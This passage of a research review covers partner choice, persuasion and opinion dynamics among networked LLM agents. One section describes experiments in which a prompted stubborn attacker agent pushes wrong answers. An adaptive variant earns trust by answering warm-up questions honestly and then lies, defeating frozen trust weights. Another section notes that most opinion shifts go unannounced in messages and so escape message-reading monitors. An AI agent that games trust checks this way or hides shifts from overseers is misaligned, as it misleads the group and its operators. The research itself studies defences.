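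That looks like a search for complementary strengths, but some conscientious hosts may have picked a partner much like themselves under a different label. Wang and colleagues had a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate samples of the candidates' writing without knowing their profiles. It gave the neurotic candidate 6.67 and the conscientious one 6.50 on a seven-point scale for conscientiousness.

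Wang and colleagues also found that hosts chose partners whose personalities were further from their own than random choice would produce. This adds little because the five marked profiles are all equally far apart, so the measure mostly reflects how often hosts chose partners with their own profile.

### Whether models prefer their own kind

The results on similarity appear to conflict:

| Study | Purpose of the choice | Attributes shown | Models from | Similar candidates |
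|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papachristou and Yuan | Friendship | Hobby, colour, location | 2023–2024 | Preferred |
| Chang and colleagues | Friendship | Five demographic attributes | 2023–2024 | Preferred, above all by politics |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Joining a social network | One demographic attribute | 2024–2025 | Preferred, but by gender only in some models |
| Wang and colleagues | Help with a task | Personality and working style | 2025 | Avoided, mainly by conscientious hosts |

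The difference in models cannot be the whole explanation, because Papachristou and Yuan got both results from the same ones. They took records of real networks, removed one contact from each person in their sample, and had a model choose a new contact for that person from a list of 5 or 15 candidates. They then estimated what had driven the choices, with the probability that person *i* links to candidate *j* given by

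$$P(i \to j) \propto d_j^{\,\theta_{PA}}\; w_{ij}^{\,\theta_H}\; c_{ij}^{\,\theta_{TC}}$$

Here d_j is the candidate's number of links, w_ij its similarity to *i* and c_ij the number of contacts they share, each rescaled. A positive θ_H means homophily and a negative one means that similar candidates were less likely to be chosen. The estimates of θ_H were:

| Network | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
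|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends at Caltech | 2.13 | 0.55 | 2.43 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | 3.47 | 1.94 | 3.92 |
| Calls and texts within a company | −0.85 | −2.44 | −0.36 |

For GPT-4o mini, doubling a candidate's similarity multiplied the candidate's odds of being picked by 4.4 at Caltech and by 0.55 in the company. The company's records class each employee as a manager or a subordinate, and the models often linked employees to managers. Papachristou and Yuan compare this to people seeking contacts who can advance their careers.

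When everyone prefers the same kind of partner, their choices can look like a preference for opposites. Suppose that half of all newcomers are "active" and half "passive", and that every one of them chooses active members. Half of the links then join two active members, and the other half join an active and a passive one. This scores −0.33 on the scale from Newman's review, even though no one was seeking an opposite. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested active against passive interests, but left the results out of their main analysis because the models seemed to interpret the labels differently. Claude 3 Haiku scored −0.32, almost exactly what a shared preference would produce. Similarly, when an extraverted host in Wang and colleagues' trials picks the conscientious candidate for a planning task, it can seem to prefer a partner unlike itself, but nearly every host without a personality made the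 same choice.

The most plausible explanation is that the models infer from the prompt what would make a good choice. Shared politics seems relevant to friendship, and a habit of finishing things seems relevant to a plan. The evidence for this is indirect, because Wang and colleagues' study differed from the earlier ones in the purpose of the choice, the attributes and the models. Papachristou and Yuan came closest to isolating the effect of the setting. They ran their test with hobbies and colours in a school, a workplace and a community, and found homophily in all three. Mentioning a workplace therefore doesn't by itself remove homophily, at least when the list contains nothing about how anyone works. A cleaner test would present the same candidates to the same model, once as possible friends and once as partners for a specific task.

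In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which facts to put on the list, and listing an attribute may itself lead a model to give it weight. Partnerships that form through conversation could reflect other preferences, and an owner could exploit a preference for conscientious candidates by writing a dishonest profile. The choices also had no consequences, since no host had to work with the partner it picked, lost anything by a bad choice or met the partner again.

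### Candidates with a track record

An agent that returns to the same candidates can learn who is reliable. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do so. In each of 50 rounds, a model handed an arithmetic question to one of two partners. Partner A was right 60% of the time and partner B 50%. The model did not know these rates, but it saw how often it had chosen each partner and how well that partner had done. Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B (2024), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). In most runs, the model settled on one partner, often B, within the first few rounds and stayed with it.

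Early luck can mislead any agent that always picks the partner with the best success rate so far. Suppose it tries each partner once, and A answers incorrectly while B answers correctly. A's success rate is now 0%. B's can fall later but will never reach 0%, so the agent never returns to A. With a 0.4 chance that A is wrong and a 0.5 chance that B is right, this would happen in 20% of runs.

A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for partners with few trials. After *t* rounds, a partner with success rate p_j over n_j trials scores

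$$p_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

After ten rounds, a partner that failed its only trial scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15. One that was right in five of nine trials scores 0.56 + 0.72 = 1.27, so the rule selects the partner that failed. In Choi and colleagues' test, this rule mostly selected A.

The task was difficult because 50 rounds are too few to identify the better partner with confidence. Even after 25 trials of each, B would look at least as good as A in more than a quarter of runs. How soon the models stopped checking is more informative. A model learns only about the partners it uses, so if it makes a mistake early, it may never see the evidence that could correct it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes this dependence in a broader test, where a model learns about a partner's strengths by delegating a task but not by taking it over. The test compares the model's decisions with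 those that would minimise its expected costs.

Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger groups, even though they had prompted the agents to balance trying new partners against using good ones. In a group of four different models answering hard science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B may well have been the best of the three smaller models, but GPT-5 had hardly tried the other two.

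In another test, ten agents running on Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two passages. The passages went to different agents at random for every question, so an agent's past success gave no clue about whom to ask next. The agents still settled on favourite partners, and their choices were worse than random ones. In MACE, Choi and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm chooses the partner. It adds a bonus like the one above and takes into account how much a candidate's last answer differs from the agent's own. MACE chose better partners and improved the answers.

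Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, made past success informative. In each of their groups of six agents, the same two always received the useful passages, though no agent knew which two. The table gives the average score of the final answers over 12 runs of 40 questions, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures their overlap with the correct answer:

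| Who chose the partner | Qwen3-32B (2025) | Gemma-4-31B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The MACE algorithm | 29.3 | 13.8 |
| The UCB rule | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| The language model, shown track records | 25.2 | 13.1 |
| Nobody: each agent reads the next one | 27.5 | 12.8 |
| Chance | 27.3 | 12.7 |

When shown partners' track records, Qwen3-32B did worse than chance, and Gemma-4-31B did slightly better. Both relied heavily on favourite partners, and agents running on Gemma-4-31B almost never changed partners. In both studies, the track records were based on the correct answers, which agents seldom have in ordinary use, so the tests were easier than real conditions in that respect.

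Choosing better partners does not guarantee better answers. Chu and colleagues let MACE keep its records for a further 40 questions and compared it with a version that started afresh. With its records, MACE sent agents to another holder of useful passages more often, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B, but the final scores did not detectably improve. They changed by −1.3 points for Qwen3-32B (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 points for Gemma-4-31B (−0.6 to +1.0).

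Agents that held useful passages were much better sources. With Qwen3-32B, the first answers from these agents scored about 52 points, against 15 for the other agents. But agents saw only one another's answers, which were about three words long, and not the passages behind them, so they had little basis for judging whether a partner's answer was better than their own. When the two answers differed, Qwen3-32B agents adopted the partner's only about a quarter of the time.

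Keeping old records can also hurt performance. In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues moved the useful passages to two other agents after the first 40 questions. Groups that kept their records then scored 1.5 points lower than groups that started afresh (interval −2.8 to −0.2). The main planned comparison, between this loss and the effect of memory when the passages stayed put, was inconclusive.

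## Experiments on persuasion, influence and the spread of errors

When candidates describe themselves in their own words, persuasion can affect both whom an agent chooses to read and how far it believes what it reads. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's pitch experiments mostly concern the first decision. Other researchers have studied the second by assigning the links between agents in advance and recording how opinions change along them.

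### Who wins links by pitching

Zhang and Krishnamurthy ran the pitch protocol on two tasks. In the first, agents answer questions about stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. The questions come from an experiment in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025). In the second, agents debate everyday topics, such as whether language-learning apps can make someone fluent. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model, wrote the debate material and reference answers, and later graded the agents' answers against those references.

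Each question comes with five snippets of text, and each agent gets one of them. The design is meant to prevent any agent from answering alone, but one snippet is enough to answer the published example from the first task. The question is which place a trader named Spear praised as the home of the northern fur trade. The fifth snippet gives both the description and the name, Spearhead, while the other four describe the journey and how the travellers met. On such a question, the agents worth consulting are those with the fifth snippet, whatever their model or role.

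In every run, agents of two types competed for links over 100 steps:

| What differed | Pairs of types | Who usually had more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Size or version of the model | Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite; GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini; Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B | The stronger model |
| Model family | GPT and Llama; Gemini and Qwen; Grok and Mistral | The proprietary model (named first) |
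| Role only | Explainer and Verifier; Comprehensive and Selective Analyst; Proponent and Opponent | The role named first |
| Role, with the stronger model in the second role | The same three pairs | Still the role named first |

The first two rows are encouraging, because attention went to the models that were probably better. The last two show that a prompt can easily override this pattern. Explainers outranked Verifiers when both ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash, and a similar test with GPT agents gave the same result. In the last row, Verifiers, Selective Analysts and Opponents came second even though only they ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash. In the debates, for example, Opponents ranked below Proponents running on the much weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Zhang and Krishnamurthy show these results in graphs. Their text gives only the direction of each result and notes that the size of the gap varied with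 the task and the pair of models.

"Influence" here means the influence ratio, the weight a type sends divided by the weight it receives, which may put Verifiers at a disadvantage. Verifiers check what others have written, so they have good reason to give others a lot of weight. Suppose each type sends half the total weight, but Verifiers receive 60% of it because they read more. Their ratio is then 0.83 and the Explainers' is 1.25, although both types have equally large audiences. Part of the apparent glass ceiling could therefore come from the division of labour between the two types.

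The protocol's rules also limit what the ranking shows, because they favour persuasive, confident pitches and give prominent types more chances to pitch. The paper reports no run with equal exposure. The experiments show that a role can matter more than the model behind it under these rules, but not how agents would choose under neutral instructions. The strongest models of late 2026 might also judge pitches better than any in the table.

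### How truths and errors spread from prominent agents

Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested how such a network affects a group's answers. They let one form, froze its links and had the agents exchange messages for five rounds. In each round, every agent read all its sources, and the weight of a link determined how much passed along it. The researchers then measured the fraction of agents with a correct answer and the fraction that hallucinated, meaning that they stated something false as fact, and averaged the results over 50 questions.

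In capability-aligned networks, correct answers became more common and hallucinations rarer from round to round, while the reverse happened in misaligned networks. Hallucinations that started with central agents spread quickly and widely, but those that started with peripheral agents often stayed at the periphery.

The meaning of "aligned" in this test is less clear. Zhang and Krishnamurthy define a stronger agent as one with a newer or larger model, but here every agent ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash. They also say they balanced the two types so that both were right about equally often at the start. The difference between the networks must therefore have another source, most likely whether the central agents started with true or false content. The caption for the graphs compares aligned with misaligned networks, but the main text compares errors with truths that start from central agents. The safest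 reading is that whatever a central agent starts with spreads further. We can infer little from that about whether pitching tends to put errors at the centre.

The earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues supports that reading. They fixed the links among 100 agents running on open models such as Llama 3 8B, and gave some agents correct documents, some incorrect ones and some none. More agents ended up correct when the influential ones had correct documents. Errors could also spread to agents that had been right.

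Jain and colleagues model this process by giving each possible state of an agent (truthful, hallucinating or "don't know") a score that depends on its documents, its current state and its neighbours' answers. The probability of moving to state *z* is

$$P(z) = \frac{e^{r_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{r_{z'}}}$$

where r_z is the score of state *z*. If each neighbour with a wrong answer adds 0.5 to the score for hallucinating, three such neighbours multiply the odds of that state by about 4.5. An agent with good evidence starts from low odds, but they are not zero, so it can still give way when enough neighbours are wrong.

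### Weakening links from the favoured role

If the wrong agents dominate, an obvious response is to turn them down. Zhang and Krishnamurthy did this by reducing the weight of every new link from the favoured type, R, to the other type, B:

$$w_\beta(u,v) = \big[\,w(u,v) - \beta\,\big]_+ \quad \text{if } u \text{ is of type R and } v \text{ of type B}$$

The program subtracts β from each of the three kinds of weight and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a Verifier gives one Explainer weights of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, and gives another Verifier the remaining 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. With β = 0.2, the Explainer's total falls from 2.30 to 1.70, and its share of the weight that this event adds falls from 77% to 71%. Links between Explainers keep their full weight.

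In the misaligned setting, answers to the story questions improved as β rose, though the paper calls the overall increase modest. In the aligned setting, they gradually got worse. The quality of the debate answers followed the same pattern. Concentrating attention on a few agents can therefore help a group, and removing that concentration can do harm.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy conclude that developers should preserve or strengthen preferential attachment in the aligned case. Their experiment supports preserving it but did not test strengthening it, because β can only weaken links. Weakening links also reduces total communication. Removing the same weight from randomly chosen links would show whether results in the misaligned case improved because agents heard less from Explainers or because they communicated less overall. To use the method, a developer must know whether the case is aligned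 or misaligned, which requires questions with known answers.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Some of the researchers who study how far agents believe what they read use a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It extends the DeGroot model, in which members repeatedly average the opinions they hear, by letting each member hold on to its starting view:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

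Here b_i(t) is the probability that agent *i* gives to a particular answer after round *t*, and s_i is its starting view. The stubbornness γ_i sets how strongly the starting view continues to influence the agent. The inertia α_i sets how much of its current view the agent keeps from one round to the next. The weights w_ij set how much each neighbour *j* influences agent *i*, and they add up to 1 across its neighbours.

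Take an agent that starts out 90% sure that Alice's book is in the attic, while its neighbours give this a probability of 10% and never change their minds. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, its belief falls to 58% after one round, 45% after two, and 37% in the end. That final value is one third of its own starting view plus two thirds of its neighbours' view. The two thirds is the peer pull, ψ, which in general is

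$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

If γ is 0, the peer pull is 1, and nothing ties the agent to its starting view. A single member that never changes its view will then eventually bring a whole connected group of such agents to that view, however little weight they give that member.

### What one stubborn agent can do

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested the model on groups of language-model agents that answered multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent was an attacker. Its prompt presented a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own belief and told it to defend that answer and rebut the others. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, with 100 commonsense questions and 100 about which software tool suits a request.

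After each round, the agents stated a probability for every option. Abedini and colleagues later fitted the equation, which the agents never saw, to these numbers. The fit was close, with an R² between 0.851 and 0.982, where 1 would be perfect. When they fitted it only to the rounds through round 7 and predicted the last three, R² was between 0.766 and 0.968. But opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast that simply repeated round 7 might also do well, and the published table doesn't include one. The prompts also assigned degrees of stubbornness and persuasiveness, the same traits that the equation describes.

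The model makes a more specific prediction about where an attacker does most harm. If the attacker never changes its mind, its share of the group's final average opinion in a fully connected group of *N* agents is

$$r_a = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{w_a\,\psi}{1-\psi(1-w_a)}$$

where w_a is the share of attention that each of the others pays it. Abedini and colleagues derive similar formulas for a star. The table applies them to six agents with ψ = 2/3 who divide their attention equally, and sets the results beside the measured success of the attacks. An attack succeeds on an agent if it starts with the correct answer and ends with a wrong one, on questions that the group answers correctly when there is no attacker.

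| Attacker's position | Share of the final opinion (calculated) | Success rate (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 72% | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 40% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order of the results can be compared, and it matches the prediction. Even at the edge of the network, the attacker gets more than an equal share (17%) through stubbornness alone. At the centre, it has no competition for attention because the other agents read only the attacker. In networks that agents build themselves, a stubborn agent that pitches itself well may gain a central position that no designer would have given it.

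### Three remedies and their costs

Abedini and colleagues tried the three defences that the equation suggests: making the other agents harder to sway, adding more agents, and reducing the attention the attacker receives.

Prompts that made the other agents more stubborn and persuasive generally lowered the attacker's success rate. They hardly helped Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which had trouble keeping to its assigned traits. Agents made stubborn in this way will resist justified corrections as well as false claims. Increasing the group from four agents to eight also generally lowered the attacker's success rate, but least when the attacker was at the centre of a star network.

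For the third defence, a program run by the system's owner scored each agent on questions with known answers, and attached a trust weight to every message that the agent sent. The prompts told readers to follow the highly trusted agents rather than the majority. Abedini and colleagues tested three versions. The "warm-up" version set the weights after ten initial questions and then froze them. The "spot check" version started with equal weights and updated them on a random fifth of the later questions. The third version combined the two. An adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and began to lie afterwards. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

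| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary attacker, spot checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up and spot checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

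Against an ordinary attacker, warm-up trust worked well for every model, and spot checks helped four of the five. But when an attacker first earned trust by behaving honestly, frozen trust weights were far worse than no defence. With GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 95% because the prompts now told the other agents to believe it. Spot checks reversed much of the increase, but three of the models were still more vulnerable than they had been to an ordinary attacker with no defence.

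This defence also needs a central owner who knows some of the answers, can score the agents and write the scores into every agent's prompt. Agents from different organisations that find each other through agent cards have no such owner.

### The pull of the model's own opinion

A stubborn attacker matters less if the other agents would reach the same conclusion whatever anyone told them. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in groups of 20 agents that discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from 2025. Prompts told each agent whether to start out for, against or neutral and, in most runs, how much weight to give its own view. A second model scored each message's stance.

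The groups usually came close to agreement, but not on the opinion that the DeGroot model predicts, which is the average of the starting views weighted by each agent's centrality. The model predicted the category of the final opinion (for, neutral or against) correctly 32% of the time, about the same as guessing (33%). The topic predicted the final opinion much better. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while groups discussing veganism moved in its favour.

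The network did predict how quickly the agents came to agree. In theory, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights, a number that is closer to 1 when opinions mix slowly. Disagreement should halve in about three rounds if λ₂ is 0.8 and in between six and seven if it is 0.9. Yazici and colleagues measured halving times close to the theoretical ones.

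These results appear to conflict with the good fit that Abedini and colleagues report, but the Friedkin–Johnsen model can accommodate both. The question is what an agent's "starting view" is. In the multiple-choice experiments, agents other than the attacker started with whatever the model itself believed. Yazici and colleagues assigned views by prompt, and the model's own opinion may have kept pulling underneath. Suppose every agent is at least slightly stubborn and the view it returns to, s_i, is the model's opinion *m* rather than the assigned one. The only point at which the group can then come to rest is

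$$b_i = m \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

whatever the assigned views were and whoever sat at the centre. Agents that share a model would in effect have one more neighbour, which never changes its mind and which nobody can disconnect. Yazici and colleagues didn't fit this version of the model, so it remains a conjecture, but it would explain why the topic mattered and the starting positions did not.

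*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) shows when persuasion can move agents away from their model's own view. In 4,400 runs, the researchers placed 18 to 42 agents on networks copied from Twitter and told one or two of them to campaign on a policy statement. Agents could follow and unfollow one another during a run. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured every other agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities that the model gave to seven possible answers. Average opinion generally moved away from the model's own view and towards the persuader's when there was only one persuader, but ended much closer to the model's own view when there were two opposing persuaders.

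When two persuaders competed, each message an agent saw from one of them was associated with a small shift toward that persuader's position. Over a whole run, these shifts added up to 0.16 to 0.26 for one side and 0.22 to 0.32 for the other. Agents that were not told to persuade also had an effect when they passed on a persuader's position. This effect was usually about a tenth as large as that of reading the persuader directly, but it was just as large for one side's messages among agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Blocking an unreliable source may therefore not be enough once other agents have begun to repeat its claims.

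In runs with one persuader, by contrast, the number of messages an agent saw hardly predicted its next shift, and network density mattered more. In the densest of the five networks, between 22% and 52% of agents moved clearly towards the persuader, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. Agents in a dense network also read many peers who aren't campaigning, which may dilute the persuader's message. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers derived each agent's initial opinion from its position in the network.

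Only 0.18% of the agents' messages announced a reversal, and 12.4% softened an earlier position. A developer who monitored such a group by reading its messages would have missed most of the changes in position.

### Labels and knowledge

If a shared model pulls every agent towards the same answer, mixing models should change what a group concludes. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* with groups of 48 agents that judged medical statements, such as whether a certain drug treats asthma. The 15 models all came from the Llama 3 family and had eight billion parameters. One was a generalist, and the other 14 had further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or cybersecurity. In each of ten rounds, agents saw their neighbours' job titles and how many of those neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, but no written messages.

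When Savcisens and colleagues gave random job titles to agents that all ran on the generalist model, the agents revised their beliefs about twice as much per round but often reversed those changes. The share of agents holding the most common belief rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points during a run. When the researchers mixed in the specialist models, that share rose by 17 to 19 points. Giving the specialists titles that matched their training made no detectable difference.

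The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because agents on a single model mostly agreed from the start and had little room to converge, while the mixed groups started with only 70% on the same side. In the mixed groups, neighbours also consistently followed a few agents, though differences between agents explained less than 6% of the variation in influence. Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy, so their main results don't show whether the influential agents were the medical specialists.

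A role brought a lasting advantage in the pitch experiments, where agents wrote their own pitches, but a job title did little here, where neighbours saw only the title and a verdict without reasons. The Explainers' lead therefore probably came from how they wrote, not from the word "Explainer". The evidence is indirect because "chemist" names a field, while "Explainer" describes a way of behaving.

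### Confidence as a substitute for competence

A reader who can't check an answer has to rely on signs that its author knows the subject. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) studied which of these signs predict an agent's influence. They had five agents, all linked to one another, discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and varied the agents' roles (such as doctor or careless student) and writing styles. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models.

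Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to each question separately. In that model, the group's final belief is a weighted average of the members' starting beliefs, and an agent's influence, π_j, is its weight in that average. The weights varied greatly from question to question, so the group in effect selected different experts for different questions without being trained to.

Confidence was among the strongest predictors of influence. Bause and colleagues measure it by how concentrated an agent's starting belief is:

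$$C_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} s_{j,c}\,\ln s_{j,c}$$

where s_{j,c} is the probability that agent *j* gives to option *c*, and *d* is the number of options. With five options, an agent that puts 96% on one and 1% on each of the others has a confidence of 0.86. With 60% on one and 10% on each of the others, it has 0.24. The formula ignores whether the favoured option is correct. Confidence relative to the other agents predicted influence better than confidence alone, and influence was concentrated on a few agents that stuck to their starting views.

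A statistical model that used confidence and several related measures identified whether an agent would be the most influential with 90% accuracy. This is a modest improvement over always answering "no", which would be right about 80% of the time because four of the five agents are not the most influential. The same measures explained about 70% of the variation in agents' influence, which is better evidence that they are related to influence.

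Following confident agents can pay off. In one of Bause and colleagues' examples, most of the group started out wrong, and the most confident agent won it over to the correct answer. More able agents also tended to have more influence overall. To work out when this helps, Bause and colleagues split the group's expected squared error into two parts:

$$\text{group error} = \sum_j \pi_j\, r_j - D_\pi$$

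The first part is the members' own errors, r_j, weighted by influence. The second, D_π, is the diversity of their starting beliefs, which reduces the error because different mistakes partly cancel out. Giving all the influence to one agent reduces D_π to zero, so that agent must be more accurate than the others by enough to make up for the lost diversity.

Suppose a question has ten options. One of five agents puts 90% on the correct answer, and the other four are uninformed and spread their belief evenly. Bause and colleagues' formulas imply that following one agent beats an equal average as long as the group picks an uninformed agent less than 67% of the time. The limit is this high because an uninformed agent doesn't favor any wrong answer, while averaging dilutes the informed agent's belief. If the group always follows the confident agent, but that agent is sometimes just as sure of a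 wrong answer, following it beats averaging as long as it is wrong less than 42% of the time. That limit would be lower if the other four agents had useful information.

Confidence is therefore a reasonable guide when agents are honest and can roughly judge how much they know, but it fails when an agent sounds surer than it should. Abedini and colleagues' attackers were extreme cases, because their prompts told them to defend a randomly chosen answer.

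### When persuasion decides who is heard and what is believed

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the attention w_a that an agent receives can reflect both how much of its text others read and how much they credit each message. The two effects multiply. Consider again the fully connected group of six with one stubborn agent, where ψ is 2/3:

| How others treat the stubborn agent | Its share of their attention | Its share of the final opinion |
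|---|---|---|
| Like everyone else | 20% | 40% |
| They read twice as much from it | 33% | 50% |
| They also find each message twice as convincing | 50% | 58% |

An accurate agent would gain just as much from the same skill. Skill in persuasion increases an agent's influence, and whether that helps the group depends on how closely the skill goes with being right. The two went together to some extent in Bause and colleagues' discussions. In the pitch experiments, a change of role was enough to stop a type's influence from matching the strength of its model.

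A group can also lose a safeguard when its agents choose sources and judge their messages on the same basis. If the bases differ, the second decision can catch mistakes in the first. Suppose an agent has a wrong answer, and there is a 30% chance that another agent will choose to read it. If the reader judges the answer independently of that choice and has a 30% chance of believing it, the reader accepts the error 9% of the time. If both decisions depend only on how confident the first agent sounds, a reader that chooses the agent will also believe it, and the error is accepted 30% of the time.

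None of these experiments measures how strongly the two decisions depend on each other. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the network before they tracked the answers, and the other researchers set the initial links themselves. But the pitch protocol's instructions link the decisions by telling targets to choose sources partly for their confidence, which Bause and colleagues found strongly predicts influence once discussion begins. To separate the decisions, a designer could have targets compare the source's snippet with their own and choose sources for the relevance of their evidence.

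## Simulations in which agents form and drop ties freely

In most of the experiments so far, software decided which agents could meet, and links were permanent once formed. In free-running simulations, agents message each other freely and choose whom to meet, and a tie ends unless one of them maintains it. Some of these simulations have no task. In others, agents play games in which they lose points if they have a bad partner, and reputation influences how they treat one another.

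### Fifty agents without a task

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of 50 agents that was run ten times from the same starting point. Each agent ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from February 2026, and had a persona (a description of an invented person) and a memory that it wrote itself. Agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or talk in group workspaces. An agent woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and could then read, write, save something to memory or stop. The agents had no assigned goal and no list of candidates to contact.

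Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if one messaged, mentioned or read the other, and counted a pair as lasting once it had stayed in contact for seven hours in a row. At first, nearly every agent was in contact with many others, but most pairs soon lost contact. Of the pairs with a shorter streak, 56.5% lost contact in any given hour and 4.2% became lasting. A pair that was out of contact had a 1.4% chance per hour of resuming. Over the 56 hours compared, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs (6.6%) became lasting, which gave each agent about three lasting partners.

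A "lasting" pair had an 81.4% chance of continuing from one hour to the next, so the average streak ended only about five hours after it qualified as lasting.

The longer two agents had been in contact, the more likely they were to continue. Alisch and colleagues describe this as reinforcement, but the same pattern would appear if contact had no effect and some pairs suited each other better from the start. Suppose half of all pairs have a 90% chance of continuing each hour and the other half have a 30% chance. Among pairs still in contact, the average chance of continuing is 60% after the first hour of contact and 84% after the third, because most of the pairs with a 30% chance have dropped out by then.

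### Which ties would form again

The ten runs had identical personas, starting memories and schedules. They differed only because a language model's output is partly random, which also changed the timing of the agents' turns. A tie that forms in only one run is therefore probably due to chance.

Alisch and colleagues counted the pairs that formed lasting ties in several runs and compared the counts with two baselines to find out how many ties reflected more than chance. In the first baseline, all pairs are equally likely to last. The second keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each run but shuffles who they are, because two agents with many partners will often pair up by chance.

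| Pair became lasting in at least | Observed pairs | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 runs | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs formed in four or more runs, nearly twice as many as sociability alone would produce. Something about those particular agents probably drew them together, but the excess is only about 11 pairs. The table also implies that 370 pairs became lasting in exactly one run. The average run had 81 lasting pairs, and 37 of them were of this kind. A network drawn from only one run would therefore typically show a set of lasting ties of which almost half appeared in none of the other nine runs.

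The overall shape of the network was easier to reproduce. Of 37 measures, such as clustering and the rate at which pairs became lasting, 32 met the study's criterion for stability. A measure passes if its standard deviation across runs is less than 71% of its mean. This is lenient, but most measures varied far less. One run can therefore give a fair idea of how dense such a network will be, but a poor idea of which agents will be connected, and whether attention goes to reliable agents depends on those connections.

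### Personality and tone

Differences between two agents' personality questionnaire results did not predict which pairs lasted, and similarity between their persona texts did so only weakly. By contrast, models that pick friends from a list strongly prefer similar candidates. Alisch and colleagues suggest that a model given a list of attributes naturally bases its choice on them, whereas their agents had to learn about one another through conversation.

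The tone of the first two hours of contact was a better predictor. To measure it, Alisch and colleagues ran each message through other language models and used the models' internal activity to score it for 11 emotions, such as anger and pride, and 241 traits. They subtracted the average scores of all agents at the time, which left a list of deviations for each agent, d_A and d_B, and computed

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A\rVert\,\lVert d_B\rVert}$$

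Alignment is 1 if both agents differ from the average in the same direction and −1 if they differ in opposite directions. Aligned pairs that were also far from the average became lasting at 1.24 times the usual rate when measured by emotions and 1.30 times when measured by traits, which raises the hourly chance from 4.2% to between 5.2% and 5.5%. Mismatched pairs did so at as little as 0.59 times the usual rate. Neither alignment nor distance from the average made a clear difference on its own.

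How much two agents said to each other was a better predictor of whether their tie lasted than the similarity of their personas or the tone of their first contact. Alisch and colleagues trained a statistical model on nine runs and tested it on the tenth. Its score is the chance that it ranks a pair that lasted above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Persona similarity scored 0.55 and first-contact tone 0.65. The number of early messages and how mutual they were, together with each agent's previous activity, scored 0.75. Adding tone to the message counts improved the score by only 0.001, so matching tone may largely be a by-product of a lively exchange.

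### Ties stored in memory

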